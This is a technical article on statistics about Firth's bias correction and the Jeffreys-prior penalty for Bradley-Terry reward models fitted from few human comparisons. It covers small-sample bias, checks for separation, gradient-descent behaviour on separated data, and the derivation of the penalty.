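# Firth's correction and the Jeffreys-prior penalty for reward models fitted from few human comparisons

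## Learning a reward from comparisons, and why few labels distort it

A reward model is a function that gives each response of an AI system a numerical score. The response may be a paragraph of text or the path of a robot arm. Reinforcement learning needs a number to optimise, but people find it easier to say which of two responses they prefer than to grade either on a fixed scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers therefore fit the reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, and an optimiser then trains the system, called the policy, to produce responses that score well.

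The usual way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which works well when there are many comparisons. With only a few dozen, it places the scores too far apart on average. Statisticians found the same bias long ago in logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. In 1993 David Firth published a correction that removes the leading part of this bias. For logistic regression, the correction amounts to adding a penalty based on the Jeffreys prior from Bayesian statistics.

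### From a comparison to a likelihood

Suppose a person reads two responses, A and B, to the same prompt and picks A. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) represents this choice as a triplet of the context, the preferred response and the rejected one. The algebra is easier if we fix an order within each pair and use a label, as *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) does. Here y_i = 1 if the person preferred the first response in comparison i, and y_i = 0 if they preferred the second.

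The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these labels to scores. It gives each response a strength p > 0 and sets the probability that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, does, turns this into

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is called the margin. It equals the log-odds of preferring A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that A wins to the probability that it loses. A margin of 0 means A has an even chance of winning, 1 means a 73 per cent chance, and 2 means an 88 per cent chance.

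Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the margins unchanged, so comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards, not their level, however many are collected. They do determine the scale of those differences, because one unit of reward is one unit of log-odds. A model whose margins are all 30 per cent too large will therefore overestimate how often people agree.

A linear reward model adds one assumption. Let φ(A) be a list of d numbers describing response A, such as its length, its politeness or the output of some neural network, and let the reward be the weighted sum θᵀφ(A), with one weight for each feature. The margin in comparison i is then θᵀx_i, where x_i is the feature vector of the first response minus that of the second. With q_i = σ(θᵀx_i) for the predicted preference probability, the log-likelihood of n comparisons is

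ℓ(θ) = Σ [ y_i log q_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − q_i) ].

This is a logistic regression on feature differences, with no intercept. An intercept would represent a preference for whichever response is listed first, which the Bradley-Terry model does not include. Many preference files list the winner first in every row, and software that adds an intercept by default will fit such a file perfectly using the intercept alone. Anything the two responses share, such as the length of the prompt, cancels in the subtraction and receives no weight.

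The maximum likelihood estimate is the weight vector that makes the observed comparisons most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood ℓ to zero gives Σ (y_i − q_i) x_i = 0, which a computer solves by iteration. Because ℓ is concave, the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global.

Whether a real reward model fits this description depends on which parts the developer trains. In the common architecture that Lambert describes, a small linear head computes the score from a language model's final hidden state. A developer who freezes the language model and fits only the head is doing exactly the logistic regression above, but training the whole network changes the features as well as the weights. Several recent personalisation systems take the first approach. Barreto and colleagues learn shared features from many raters, then freeze them and fit only each new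 user's weights. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same two steps and call the second "a plain logistic regression problem".

### One pair, compared five times

The difficulty appears even in the smallest case, with one pair of responses and one feature x = 1, so that θ is the margin between A and B. Five people compare the two responses and A wins four times. If q is the probability that A wins, the log-likelihood is 4 log q + log(1 − q), which peaks at q = 4/5, and the fitted margin is log(0.8 / 0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

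Five answers are thin evidence, and the Fisher information expresses how thin. It is a matrix that measures how precisely the data determine the weights. For this model it is

I(θ) = Σ v_i x_i x_iᵀ, with v_i = q_i(1 − q_i).

A comparison contributes the most information when both outcomes are equally likely (v_i = 0.25) and almost none when everyone would answer alike. In the example, the information is 5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.8. The usual standard error is the square root of the inverse of the information, 1.12, which is nearly as large as the estimate.

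If we repeated the exercise many times, each time with new people from the same population, the estimates would differ, and their variance measures how much. Their average may also differ from the value the estimator approaches with unlimited data. This difference is called small-sample bias, and it does not mean that the annotators are prejudiced. Collecting more labels for each fit reduces both bias and variance. Averaging the estimates from many small fits reduces only the variance. If a company fits a separate model for each of a thousand users, the margins will therefore tend to err in the same direction across models.

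The observed share of wins equals the true probability on average over repeated samples, but converting it to log-odds introduces bias because the relationship between the two is curved. If A truly wins 80 per cent of the time, the true margin is 1.39. In samples of ten, seven wins and nine wins are equally far from the expected eight, but seven wins give a margin of log(7/3) = 0.85, which is 0.54 too low, and nine wins give log 9 = 2.20, which is 0.81 too high. The average of these two margins is 1.52. The same curvature pushes the margin too far below zero for a response that usually loses, so the estimate is too large in magnitude on average whichever response is better. At an even chance, the errors cancel.

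A second-order expansion of the log-odds curve puts a size on this. For one pair compared n times the bias is roughly

(2q − 1) / (2nq(1 − q)),

which at q = 0.8 comes to 1.9/n. With twenty comparisons that is 0.09. An exact calculation over all possible outcomes agrees closely, giving an average fitted margin of 1.47 against the true 1.39. It has to leave out the 1 per cent of samples in which A wins all twenty times, for which the estimate is infinite. With only five comparisons that happens in a third of all samples.

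For one margin and one feature, a bias of 0.09 hardly matters beside a standard error of 0.56, but the bias becomes more important as features are added. When the true margins are modest and no single comparison dominates the fit, the leading part of the bias in θ is about θ·d/n, so the weights are inflated by a fraction of roughly κ = d/n. With ten comparisons per weight, the inflation is around 10 per cent. With two per weight, the formula gives 50 per cent, but the approximation is no longer accurate at that ratio and the actual distortion is typically worse. Adding features raises κ even where it hardly changes the standard error of any one weight.

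All this assumes that some set of weights reproduces the true preference probabilities. The model is misspecified if none does, perhaps because the user cares about something that no feature records. The fit then approaches the best-fitting weights, which in the analysis of Pukdee and colleagues are those whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, on average over the compared pairs. A small-sample correction addresses the distance between the estimate and those weights, but not the distance between those weights and the user's actual preferences.

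### Where labels are few

General-purpose reward models can be trained on large datasets, such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which contains about 160,000 pairs for training helpful and harmless assistants. But a typical dataset has only one label per pair, according to *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which describes human preference labels as sparse, noisy and costly. By the paper's calculation, estimating the preference probability of a single pair to within ten percentage points takes between 28 and 97 labels when that probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the confidence required. Nobody pays for that many labels on every pair in a dataset. A linear model avoids the expense by pooling pairs, so it depends instead on the number of comparisons per weight, which becomes small when the reward has to describe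 one person.

Personal assistants are the clearest case of fitting a reward from few comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers and fitted each one's weights from 15 comparisons. In a second set of 15 comparisons, the same volunteers preferred the personalised answers to those of the unmodified GPT-4o 67 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment with 40 answers from each user, the researchers saw little gain from using more than six features. Barreto and colleagues fit many more weights, usually 32 and sometimes 128, to 10, 30 or 50 comparisons.

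In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) assume that no single user will annotate thousands of examples, so they start from a fixed questionnaire. A language model proposes 20 features, such as how humorous an explanation is, and they fit the reward to half of the user's answers (50 in one dataset and about 64 in the other). Each answer is a choice among three or four responses. The model for these choices reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are only two options. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) also uses this model for a single user's linear reward.

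Specialist judgement is scarce because specialists are busy and expensive. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers how much a given reader cares about each of 29 criteria for summaries of radiology reports, 21 for image captions and 16 for short stories. Language models played the readers, including an emergency doctor, which let the researchers vary the number of comparisons from 10 to 500.

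The smallest samples come from robotics. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes pairwise queries, in which the robot shows two trajectories and the person picks one, as a low-effort way to learn a reward. In a user study in *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), 25 participants answered six such queries for each task under each method. The reward had four features for an arm carrying a cup across a cluttered table and five for a delivery robot choosing a route through streets.

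| Setting | Weights (d) | Comparisons (n) | κ = d/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, where extra features stop helping | 6 | 40 | 0.15 |
| Thonet and colleagues, questionnaire | 20 | 50 to 64 | 0.31 to 0.40 |
| Tung and colleagues, tabletop arm | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Tung and colleagues, delivery robot | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |
| Barreto and colleagues, 32 features | 32 | 10 to 50 | 0.64 to 3.2 |
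| Shen and colleagues, three tasks | 16 to 29 | 10 to 500 | 0.03 to 2.9 |

Textbook theory for logistic regression is most reliable when κ is a few hundredths, and only the largest budgets of Shen and colleagues come near that. When κ exceeds 1, there are more weights than comparisons and plain maximum likelihood has no sensible answer, so several of these systems use something else. Shenfeld and colleagues add a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Tung and colleagues confine the weight vector to a ball of radius one and average over the vectors that remain plausible. Thonet and colleagues, however, write down the unpenalised likelihood.

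The researchers in these projects probably would not have noticed inflated weights, given how they measured success. Tung and colleagues report the correlation between the learned and the true reward, while Barreto and colleagues and Thonet and colleagues report the share of choices predicted correctly. Multiplying every weight by 1.5 changes none of these figures. The scale of the reward comes up only where Thonet and colleagues explain why they prefer to train their policies on rankings of responses. One reason is that the range of the raw rewards varies from user to user with the fitted weights and can make training unstable. Inflated weights would produce this kind of problem, but so would users who simply hold stronger preferences.

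Shen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on small samples. They fitted weights to three different samples of comparisons from the same simulated user and measured the distance between the results. The largest possible distance is 2, because the weights are non-negative and sum to one. With 25 comparisons, maximum likelihood gave average distances of 1.00, 1.59 and 1.40 on the three tasks, and with 500 the distances fell to 0.28, 0.33 and 0.17. These distances reflect variance but can't show whether the overall scale of the weights is inflated, because the weights must sum to one. A separate simulation let the scale vary. It drew the true weights from a distribution with a 90 per cent range of only 0.17. With 10 comparisons, the 90 per cent intervals around the maximum likelihood weights had an average width of 11.1, yet they missed the true weights almost half the time.

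Yet the unstable weights often produced the better system. Shen and colleagues used the weights to blend specialised language models. With 100 comparisons, the simulated users on all three tasks preferred the blend from maximum likelihood to the one from the paper's steadier Bayesian estimate. On radiology summaries, the Bayesian version won only 28 per cent of the decided contests. A correction that improves the weight estimates may therefore not improve the final system, so the two have to be measured separately.

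The proof of Firth's correction for small logistic models assumes a fixed number of features, a growing number of comparisons, a correct preference model, and pairs chosen without regard to earlier answers. The settings in the table fit these assumptions poorly. Most have a large κ, people may not choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and both Shenfeld and colleagues and Tung and colleagues pick each new pair based on the answers so far. No published study appears to have tried Firth's correction on a reward model, so for now the case for it rests on theorems, measurements from other uses of logistic regression, and inference from both.

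## Checking whether the data determine the reward weights

When five people compare one pair of responses and all prefer A, the fitted margin is infinite, and the reason is clear from the raw counts. With several features, the cause is harder to spot because the estimate can be infinite even when no single feature predicts every choice. The checks below take seconds on a small dataset and should be done before any fitting.

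One check needs no labels. If the two responses in every pair have the same length, the comparisons hold no information about the weight on length. The general test is to stack the feature differences x_i as the rows of a matrix and compute its rank. If the rank is below d, some change to the weights leaves every margin unchanged. This always happens when there are fewer comparisons than features. Before paying an annotator, a developer can fix the problem by merging or removing features, or by choosing pairs whose feature differences supply the missing variation.

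### When the estimate is finite

The other checks use the labels. Let z_i be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, so that z_i = x_i if y_i = 1 and −x_i if y_i = 0. A weight vector w predicts comparison i correctly when wᵀz_i > 0. If the rank is d, every dataset falls into one of three classes, which Albert and Anderson defined in 1984:

- Complete separation: some w gives wᵀz_i > 0 for every comparison.
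- Quasi-complete separation: no w achieves that, but some nonzero w gives wᵀz_i ≥ 0 for every comparison, with equality for at least one.
- Overlap: every nonzero w gives wᵀz_i < 0 for at least one comparison.

Albert and Anderson proved that the maximum likelihood estimate is finite in every component only under overlap. Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026), in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give a short argument that covers many related models. If w separates the data, adding a positive multiple of w to any weights makes no observed choice less probable and at least one more probable, so the likelihood has no peak at any finite point. Under overlap, moving far enough in any direction makes at least one observed choice almost impossible, so the likelihood falls towards zero in every direction and must peak at a finite point.

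Suppose three comparisons on two features, detail and politeness, have z = (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (1, 1). Neither feature alone predicts every choice, because the person once chose the less polite response and once the less detailed one. The sum of the two features does predict every choice. Weights of (1, 1) give margins of 1, 1 and 2, and weights of (10, 10) give margins ten times as large. Scaling up the weights in this way keeps raising the likelihood.

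Now suppose the person sees the first pair again and reverses the answer, which adds z = (−2, 1). Only weights in the ratio 1 to 2 now avoid a mistake, by giving the disputed pair a margin of zero, a situation called quasi-complete separation. The fit gives each answer to the disputed pair a probability of one half, yet both weights still grow without bound. A single contrary answer can be enough to make the estimate finite. If the fourth answer had been z = (−1, −1) instead, for example, the data would overlap and the estimate would be finite.

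The same test works when users do more than choose between two responses. If a user picks one response out of four, as in Thonet and colleagues' questionnaires, Sablica and colleagues' criterion uses three vectors: the chosen response's vector minus that of each rejected response.

### Ford's condition for a table of items

Some developers skip the features and give each item its own score, for example when they rank a fixed set of responses or competing models. Ford showed in 1957 that the data determine these scores if and only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has beaten the other at least once. If group A won every contest against group B, raising all of A's scores together would always improve the fit.

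Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show how to check Ford's condition without trying every split of the items. They draw an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser and look for paths. If paths run both ways between two items, the fitted probability that one beats the other lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a path runs only from the first item to the second, the fitted probability that the first beats the second is exactly 1. If there is no path in either direction, the data do not determine the probability. Ford's condition holds when paths run both ways between every pair of items, and a standard algorithm checks this in time proportional to the cube of the number of items.

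The condition fails if any item has no wins or no losses. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, notes that this happened in the American National Football League in both 2007 and 2008, when each of the 32 teams played only 13 others.

A perfectly consistent annotator's answers also violate this condition. If all the answers follow one strict ranking, no path leads from a lower-ranked response back to a higher-ranked one, and the estimated scores are infinite however many pairs the annotator judges. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a margin from how often the weaker response wins, so finite scores require some wins by weaker responses.

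Comparisons can determine the weights on shared features even when they don't determine a separate score for each item, because a model with features pools evidence across items. When the items satisfy Ford's condition and the feature differences have full rank, the feature model also has overlap, since any weights that separated the comparisons would give item scores that separate them too. Most preference datasets fail Ford's condition because they never compare responses to different prompts, but they may still determine the feature weights.

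### Software that prints a number anyway

Statistical software often returns a finite number when the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth (2020), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 262 NBA games played before 3 December 2014. The Philadelphia 76ers lost all 17 of their games in the data. R's standard fitting function, `glm`, estimated their ability as −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. The maximum likelihood estimate for the 76ers is actually minus infinity, though the estimates for all the other teams are finite.

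Read literally, −19.24 gives Philadelphia about one chance in 230 million of beating San Antonio. The usual significance test points the other way. It divides the estimate by its standard error, gets −0.02, and finds no evidence that the teams differ, although San Antonio had won 13 of its 17 games. (Firth's correction always gives a finite estimate here, for reasons that belong with its derivation.)

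Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, found the same pattern in a survey about trips to a Texas lake. Everyone who had paid the annual fee had visited, and `glm` returned a coefficient of 15.98 with a standard error of 602.91, again without a warning. They conclude that such symptoms are not a reliable way to diagnose separation. The built-in check in SAS assumes overlap if the fit converges within eight iterations. Stata checks for separation, but by default it removes the features and observations responsible and fits the rest. In a reward model, that could remove the feature that best predicts the user's choices, which is why Rusch and colleagues advise against dropping it.

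### A direct test by linear programming

A linear program settles the matter without fitting anything. The version in Candès and Sur (2018), *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, becomes, for a model without an intercept,

maximise Σ wᵀz_i subject to wᵀz_i ≥ 0 for every i, and −1 ≤ w_j ≤ 1 for every weight.

Setting w = 0 satisfies all the constraints, so the maximum is at least zero. If the rank is d, a positive maximum means separation and a maximum of zero means overlap. The limits on w_j only keep the solution bounded. To tell complete from quasi-complete separation, one can maximise the smallest wᵀz_i under the same limits; the separation is complete if this maximum is positive.

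Sablica and colleagues prove that the data overlap exactly when the z_i sum to zero after each is multiplied by some strictly positive number. Such a set of multipliers is a certificate of overlap that anyone can check by hand. In the example with detail and politeness, the vectors (2, −1), (−1, 2), (1, 1) and (−1, −1) sum to zero when multiplied by 1, 1, 1 and 2, respectively.

The same example shows that testing the features one at a time is not enough. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) makes this point and notes that the linear program requires a lot of computation when there are very many features. For a few dozen weights and a few hundred comparisons, the computation is negligible. In R, the `detectseparation` package runs such a program and lists the weights with infinite estimates. Rusch and colleagues' package, `divoRce`,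 also identifies the comparisons involved. `divoRce` offers exact rational arithmetic, which helps with quasi-complete separation, where rounding can turn a zero margin into a small positive or negative one.

One more comparison may remove separation, so a developer who collects labels in batches can repeat the test after each batch. The developer can stop testing once the test finds overlap at full rank, because further comparisons cannot undo it.

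### How often small samples separate

Thomas Cover published a formula in 1965 for how often separation occurs when the labels are coin flips. It assumes that the feature differences are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Let C(n, d) be the number of the 2ⁿ possible labellings that some weight vector reproduces without error. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one comparison at a time. If some weights that reproduce the existing labels give the new pair a margin of zero, a tiny shift in either direction makes both new labels possible. Otherwise only one is. Requiring a zero margin uses up one dimension, so the first case arises for C(n, d−1) labellings. Hence C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), which leads to

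C(n, d) = 2 Σ (n−1 choose k), summed over k = 0, …, d−1.

Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the chance of separation. It equals the probability that n−1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than d heads. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, state the count for boundaries that pass through the origin, which is the case of a reward model with no intercept. For 8 features it gives:

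| Comparisons (n) | κ = d/n | Chance of separation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.67 | 89% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.40 | 18% |
| 24 | 0.33 | 4.7% |
| 28 | 0.29 | 1.0% |

The chance of separation is one half at two comparisons per weight, whatever the number of features d, and the drop around that point is steeper for larger d. For the robot tasks of Tung and colleagues, which had six answers each, the formula gives 81 per cent with four features and 97 per cent with five. These figures are only a rough guide because the queries were not random. Tung and colleagues also confined the weights to a ball, which kept the estimates finite in any case. For 32 features and 50 comparisons, the largest sample that Barreto and colleagues used with each new user, the chance is 98 per cent.

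These figures are for labels that carry no information. Real preferences make separation more likely, because the true weights already predict most choices correctly. Only the remaining mistakes need correcting, and the weights can be adjusted in all the other dimensions to do so. If people never erred, the true weights would separate the data at any sample size. Candès and Sur derived the exact boundary for separation with normally distributed features, in the limit where n and d grow together. It is κ = 1/2 for pure noise and falls towards zero as the signal strengthens. When the true margins have a standard deviation of 2, so that the better response wins about 78 per cent of the time, their formula puts the boundary near κ = 0.34, or almost three comparisons per weight.

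Careful annotators, easy pairs and a cleaning step that discards disagreements all improve the labels, but they also remove the comparisons in which the lower-reward response wins, which determine the scale of the reward weights. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) therefore recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, so that the log-odds stay moderate.

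### What gradient descent does with separated data

Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, always stops somewhere, so a developer who uses it may never notice an infinite estimate. Under overlap it settles at the finite maximum likelihood estimate, given a suitable step size and enough steps. On completely separated data there is nothing to settle at. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps the weights are approximately

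θ(t) ≈ ŵ log t,

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every observed choice a margin of at least 1. The direction of the weights converges, slowly, to that of ŵ, while their length grows without limit.

The simplest case is one pair with one feature x = 1, where A wins every time. Gradient descent from zero, with a step size of 1 on the average loss, gives a fitted margin of about 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000. The predicted chance that A loses falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 and then to 0.01 per cent with no new data, so the scale of the reward depends on when training stops.

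Accuracy on held-out comparisons does not depend on the scale of the weights, so it may improve as their direction settles. The held-out loss meanwhile gets worse, because the remaining wrong predictions become more confident. Changing the optimiser does not make the estimate finite either, although Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam can make the weights settle in a different direction. Methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model face a similar problem. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that in direct preference optimization, the best known of these methods, the implied reward difference tends to infinity when preferences are deterministic.

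Stopping training early is a remedy in principle. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied normally distributed features and a correct logistic model, with at least as many features as observations. They proved that with the right stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as data accumulate, but if training continues indefinitely, the expected loss on new data grows without bound. They also showed that early stopping behaves much like a penalty on the squared size of the weights. When the amounts of training and penalty are matched, the ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

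However, the stopping time in their proof depends on the true weights, which nobody knows. Held-out comparisons can help choose a stopping time, but a user who has answered 15 questions leaves few to hold out. A developer who stops after a fixed number of steps has therefore applied a penalty of unknown strength.

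## How Firth's correction and the Jeffreys penalty remove the leading bias

Firth's correction shrinks the weights by the amount calculated to cancel the largest term of the small-sample bias, whereas stopping training early shrinks them by an amount that nobody chose. For a single pair of responses, the correction is equivalent to adding half a win and half a loss to the record before taking the log-odds. With several features, it adds a fraction of a win and an equal fraction of a loss to every comparison, and the fraction is larger for comparisons that strongly determine their own fitted margins.

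### Half a win and half a loss

Suppose A wins s of its n comparisons with B. Maximum likelihood converts the share of wins, s/n, into a margin with the function f(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), whose curvature causes the bias. To second order, the bias is half the second derivative of f times the variance of the share, which is q(1 − q)/n. Since f″(q) = (2q − 1)/(q²(1 − q)²), the leading bias is

½ f″(q) · q(1 − q)/n = (q − ½) / (n q(1 − q)).

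Now add a wins and a losses, so that the estimate becomes log((s + a)/(n − s + a)). To the same order, this moves the estimate by

(a/n) · (1/q − 1/(1 − q)) = −2a (q − ½) / (n q(1 − q)).

The two terms cancel when a = ½, for any q. *On iterative adjustment of responses for the reduction of bias* (Kosmidis, 2009) traces this adjustment to papers by Haldane and Anscombe from 1955 and 1956. The same trade-off arises in test scoring, where Dexter Psychometrics' *Hot on the trail of Warm* (2020) describes it as biasing the estimated probability to make the log-odds less biased.

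With five comparisons and q = 0.8, the true margin is log 4 = 1.386. There are only six possible results. Five wins give a corrected margin of log 11 = 2.40, four give log 3 = 1.10 and three give log 1.4 = 0.34, and the other three results give the same values with a minus sign. Weighting each by its probability gives an average of 1.280. Maximum likelihood has no finite average to compare with this, because some of its estimates are infinite. The same calculation for larger samples gives:

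| Comparisons (n) | Maximum likelihood infinite | Average of its finite margins | Average corrected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 0.924 | 1.280 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.358 | 1.375 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 1.475 | 1.389 |

Maximum likelihood is still biased after the infinite fits are discarded. At n = 5, A won every comparison in almost all the discarded samples, so the remaining margins are much too low. At n = 10 this error slightly outweighs the usual upward bias, and at n = 20 the upward bias dominates. The corrected margin is 0.11 too low with five comparisons and within 0.003 of the true value with twenty.

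### Adjusting the equation for many features

With d features there are no simple win counts to adjust, so Firth changed the equation that defines the estimate. The gradient of the log-likelihood, called the score, is S(θ) = Σ (y_i − q_i) x_i, and maximum likelihood sets it to zero. Near the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, the score is roughly I(θ)(θ̂ − θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information. Let b(θ) be the leading bias. To move the solution from θ̂ to about θ̂ − b(θ), one solves S(θ) = I(θ) b(θ) instead of S(θ) = 0. Firth's adjusted score equation is therefore

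S(θ) + A(θ) = 0, with A(θ) = −I(θ) b(θ).

One could also fit by maximum likelihood, estimate the bias at θ̂ and subtract it. For four wins in five this gives 1.386 − 0.375 = 1.01, close to Firth's 1.10. For five wins in five it fails because the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Lunardon (2021), in *Empirical bias-reducing adjustments to estimating functions*, compare the established methods and find that all except Firth's, including the bootstrap and the jackknife, need the original estimate. Simulation-based methods such as the bootstrap can fail even when the original data overlap, because some of the simulated samples may be separated.

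A formula for A(θ) exists for any regular model. As Kosmidis (2021), in *Mean and median bias reduction*, gives it, the component for weight t is

A_t = ½ trace[ I⁻¹ (P_t + Q_t) ],

where P_t = E(S Sᵀ S_t) measures the skewness of the score. The other matrix, Q_t = −E(J S_t), measures how the curvature of the log-likelihood varies together with the score, J being minus the matrix of its second derivatives. All the expectations assume that the preference model is correct.

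### Why the adjustment is a Jeffreys penalty

In a logistic model both matrices simplify. The curvature J equals Σ v_i x_i x_iᵀ, which does not involve the labels. Since the score averages zero, Q_t is zero. For P_t, each label contributes its third central moment, v_i(1 − 2q_i), which gives

P_t = Σ v_i (1 − 2q_i) x_it x_i x_iᵀ,

where x_it is the t-th component of x_i. The derivative of v_i with respect to θ_t is also v_i(1 − 2q_i) x_it, so P_t is simply the derivative of the Fisher information with respect to θ_t. A standard identity for determinants then gives

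A_t = ½ trace( I⁻¹ ∂I/∂θ_t ) = ∂/∂θ_t [ ½ log det I(θ) ].

The adjustment is therefore the gradient of a function, and solving the adjusted equation amounts to finding a stationary point of

ℓ(θ) + ½ log det I(θ).

The added term is the Jeffreys penalty, the logarithm of a prior density that Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1946. That density is proportional to the square root of det I(θ). The determinant is large when the comparisons are informative about every weight, and each comparison is most informative when its predicted probability is one half. The penalty therefore favours weights that give predicted probabilities closer to one half. For one pair compared n times, the penalty equals ½ log(n q(1 − q)). Adding it to the log-likelihood multiplies the likelihood by q^½ (1 − q)^½, apart from a constant, which again amounts to adding half a win and half a loss to the data.

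The argument holds whenever the labels enter the log-likelihood linearly, multiplied by features. Under the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model, it therefore also applies when a user picks one response out of several, as in Thonet and colleagues' questionnaires.

### Leverage decides where the extra wins and losses go

Writing out the gradient of the penalty gives the correction in its most useful form:

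Σ { y_i − q_i + h_i (½ − q_i) } x_i = 0, with h_i = v_i x_iᵀ I(θ)⁻¹ x_i.

The number h_i is the leverage of comparison i, which lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the comparison determines its own fitted margin. The bracket can be rearranged as (y_i + h_i/2) − (1 + h_i) q_i, so the fit treats comparison i as 1 + h_i comparisons, of which the first response won y_i + h_i/2. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) gives the same adjustment for Bradley-Terry models in which every item has its own score, a method that schools use to grade essays.

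When the feature differences have full rank, the leverages sum to d, so the correction in effect adds d comparisons, half of them wins and half losses. For a user with 40 answers and a model with 6 features, it adds 6 comparisons, spread unevenly across the 40 answers. The ratio κ = d/n is therefore also the ratio of artificial to real comparisons.

Suppose the two responses differ only in detail in three comparisons and only in politeness in a fourth, by one unit each time. The person prefers the more detailed response all three times and the more polite one in the fourth. The data are separated, so both maximum likelihood weights are infinite. Each of the first three comparisons has leverage 1/3, and the fourth has leverage 1 because no other comparison involves politeness. The corrected weight on detail is log(3.5/0.5) = 1.95, which is larger than the weight on politeness, log(1.5/0.5)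 = 1.10, because three consistent answers support it rather than one.

With a constant adjustment, the estimate would depend on how the developer stores the data. Adding half a win and half a loss to each row of a file gives detail a weight of log(4.5/1.5) = 1.10 if the three answers occupy three rows, but 1.95 if one row records three wins out of three. Leverages add up when rows are merged, so Firth's estimate is the same either way. The 2009 paper by Kosmidis also describes attempts to find the best constant for a logistic regression with an intercept and one feature. Hitchcock proposed 1/4 for three distinct feature values and no adjustment for more than three. Later work showed that no constant is best for all true weights, because the leading bias depends on them. *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* (2022) uses a constant as an approximation, in effect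 replacing every leverage with the average, d/n.

The adjusted equation also explains the earlier rule that maximum likelihood inflates the weights by a fraction of about κ. The leading bias is

b(θ) = I⁻¹ Σ h_i (q_i − ½) x_i.

When margins are modest, q_i − ½ is about θᵀx_i/4 and v_i is about 1/4. If the comparisons have similar leverage, h_i is about d/n. Substituting these values makes the sum approximately (d/n) I θ, so b(θ) ≈ (d/n) θ. The bias therefore points in nearly the same direction as the weights, and cancelling it shrinks them.

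The 2009 paper tested the correction without sampling error by enumerating every possible dataset in a small design. The design had five feature values from −2 to 2, an intercept of −1 and a true weight of 1.5. With eight responses at each value, the maximum likelihood weight was on average 0.20 too high among the datasets that gave a finite estimate, while the corrected weight was on average 0.01 too high over all datasets. The mean squared error fell from 0.37 to 0.27. With four responses at each value, 16 per cent of samples gave an infinite maximum likelihood estimate. The corrected weight had almost no bias, but its mean squared error was 0.47, compared with 0.36 for maximum likelihood on the samples with finite estimates. Kosmidis warns that this comparison favours maximum likelihood.

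Hamilton and Tawn simulated data closer to a preference dataset. They assigned scores with a standard deviation of 2 to 100 items and compared each item 20 times, choosing pairs at random. Firth's correction substantially reduced the bias of the estimated scores, as did three simpler penalties.

### Finite estimates and shrinkage

In the rearranged equation, every comparison includes part of a win and part of a loss, which suggests why the corrected weights should be finite even when the data are separated. The winless Philadelphia 76ers receive a fraction of a win in each game, which keeps their estimated ability from falling to minus infinity. This is not a proof, because the leverages depend on the weights and might vanish as the weights grow. Heinze and Schemper conjectured in 2002 that the estimates are always finite, and Kosmidis and Firth proved it.

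Their theorem assumes only that the matrix with rows x_i has full rank. If any weight goes to infinity, the determinant of the Fisher information goes to zero. When the weights grow without limit in some direction w, each comparison with wᵀx_i ≠ 0 has a margin that also grows without limit, so its v_i goes to zero and it stops contributing information. The other comparisons have wᵀx_i = 0 and never contained information about that direction. The logarithm of the determinant therefore goes to minus infinity, and because the log-likelihood is never above zero, the penalised log-likelihood does too. It is finite at θ = 0, so its maximum must lie at finite weights.

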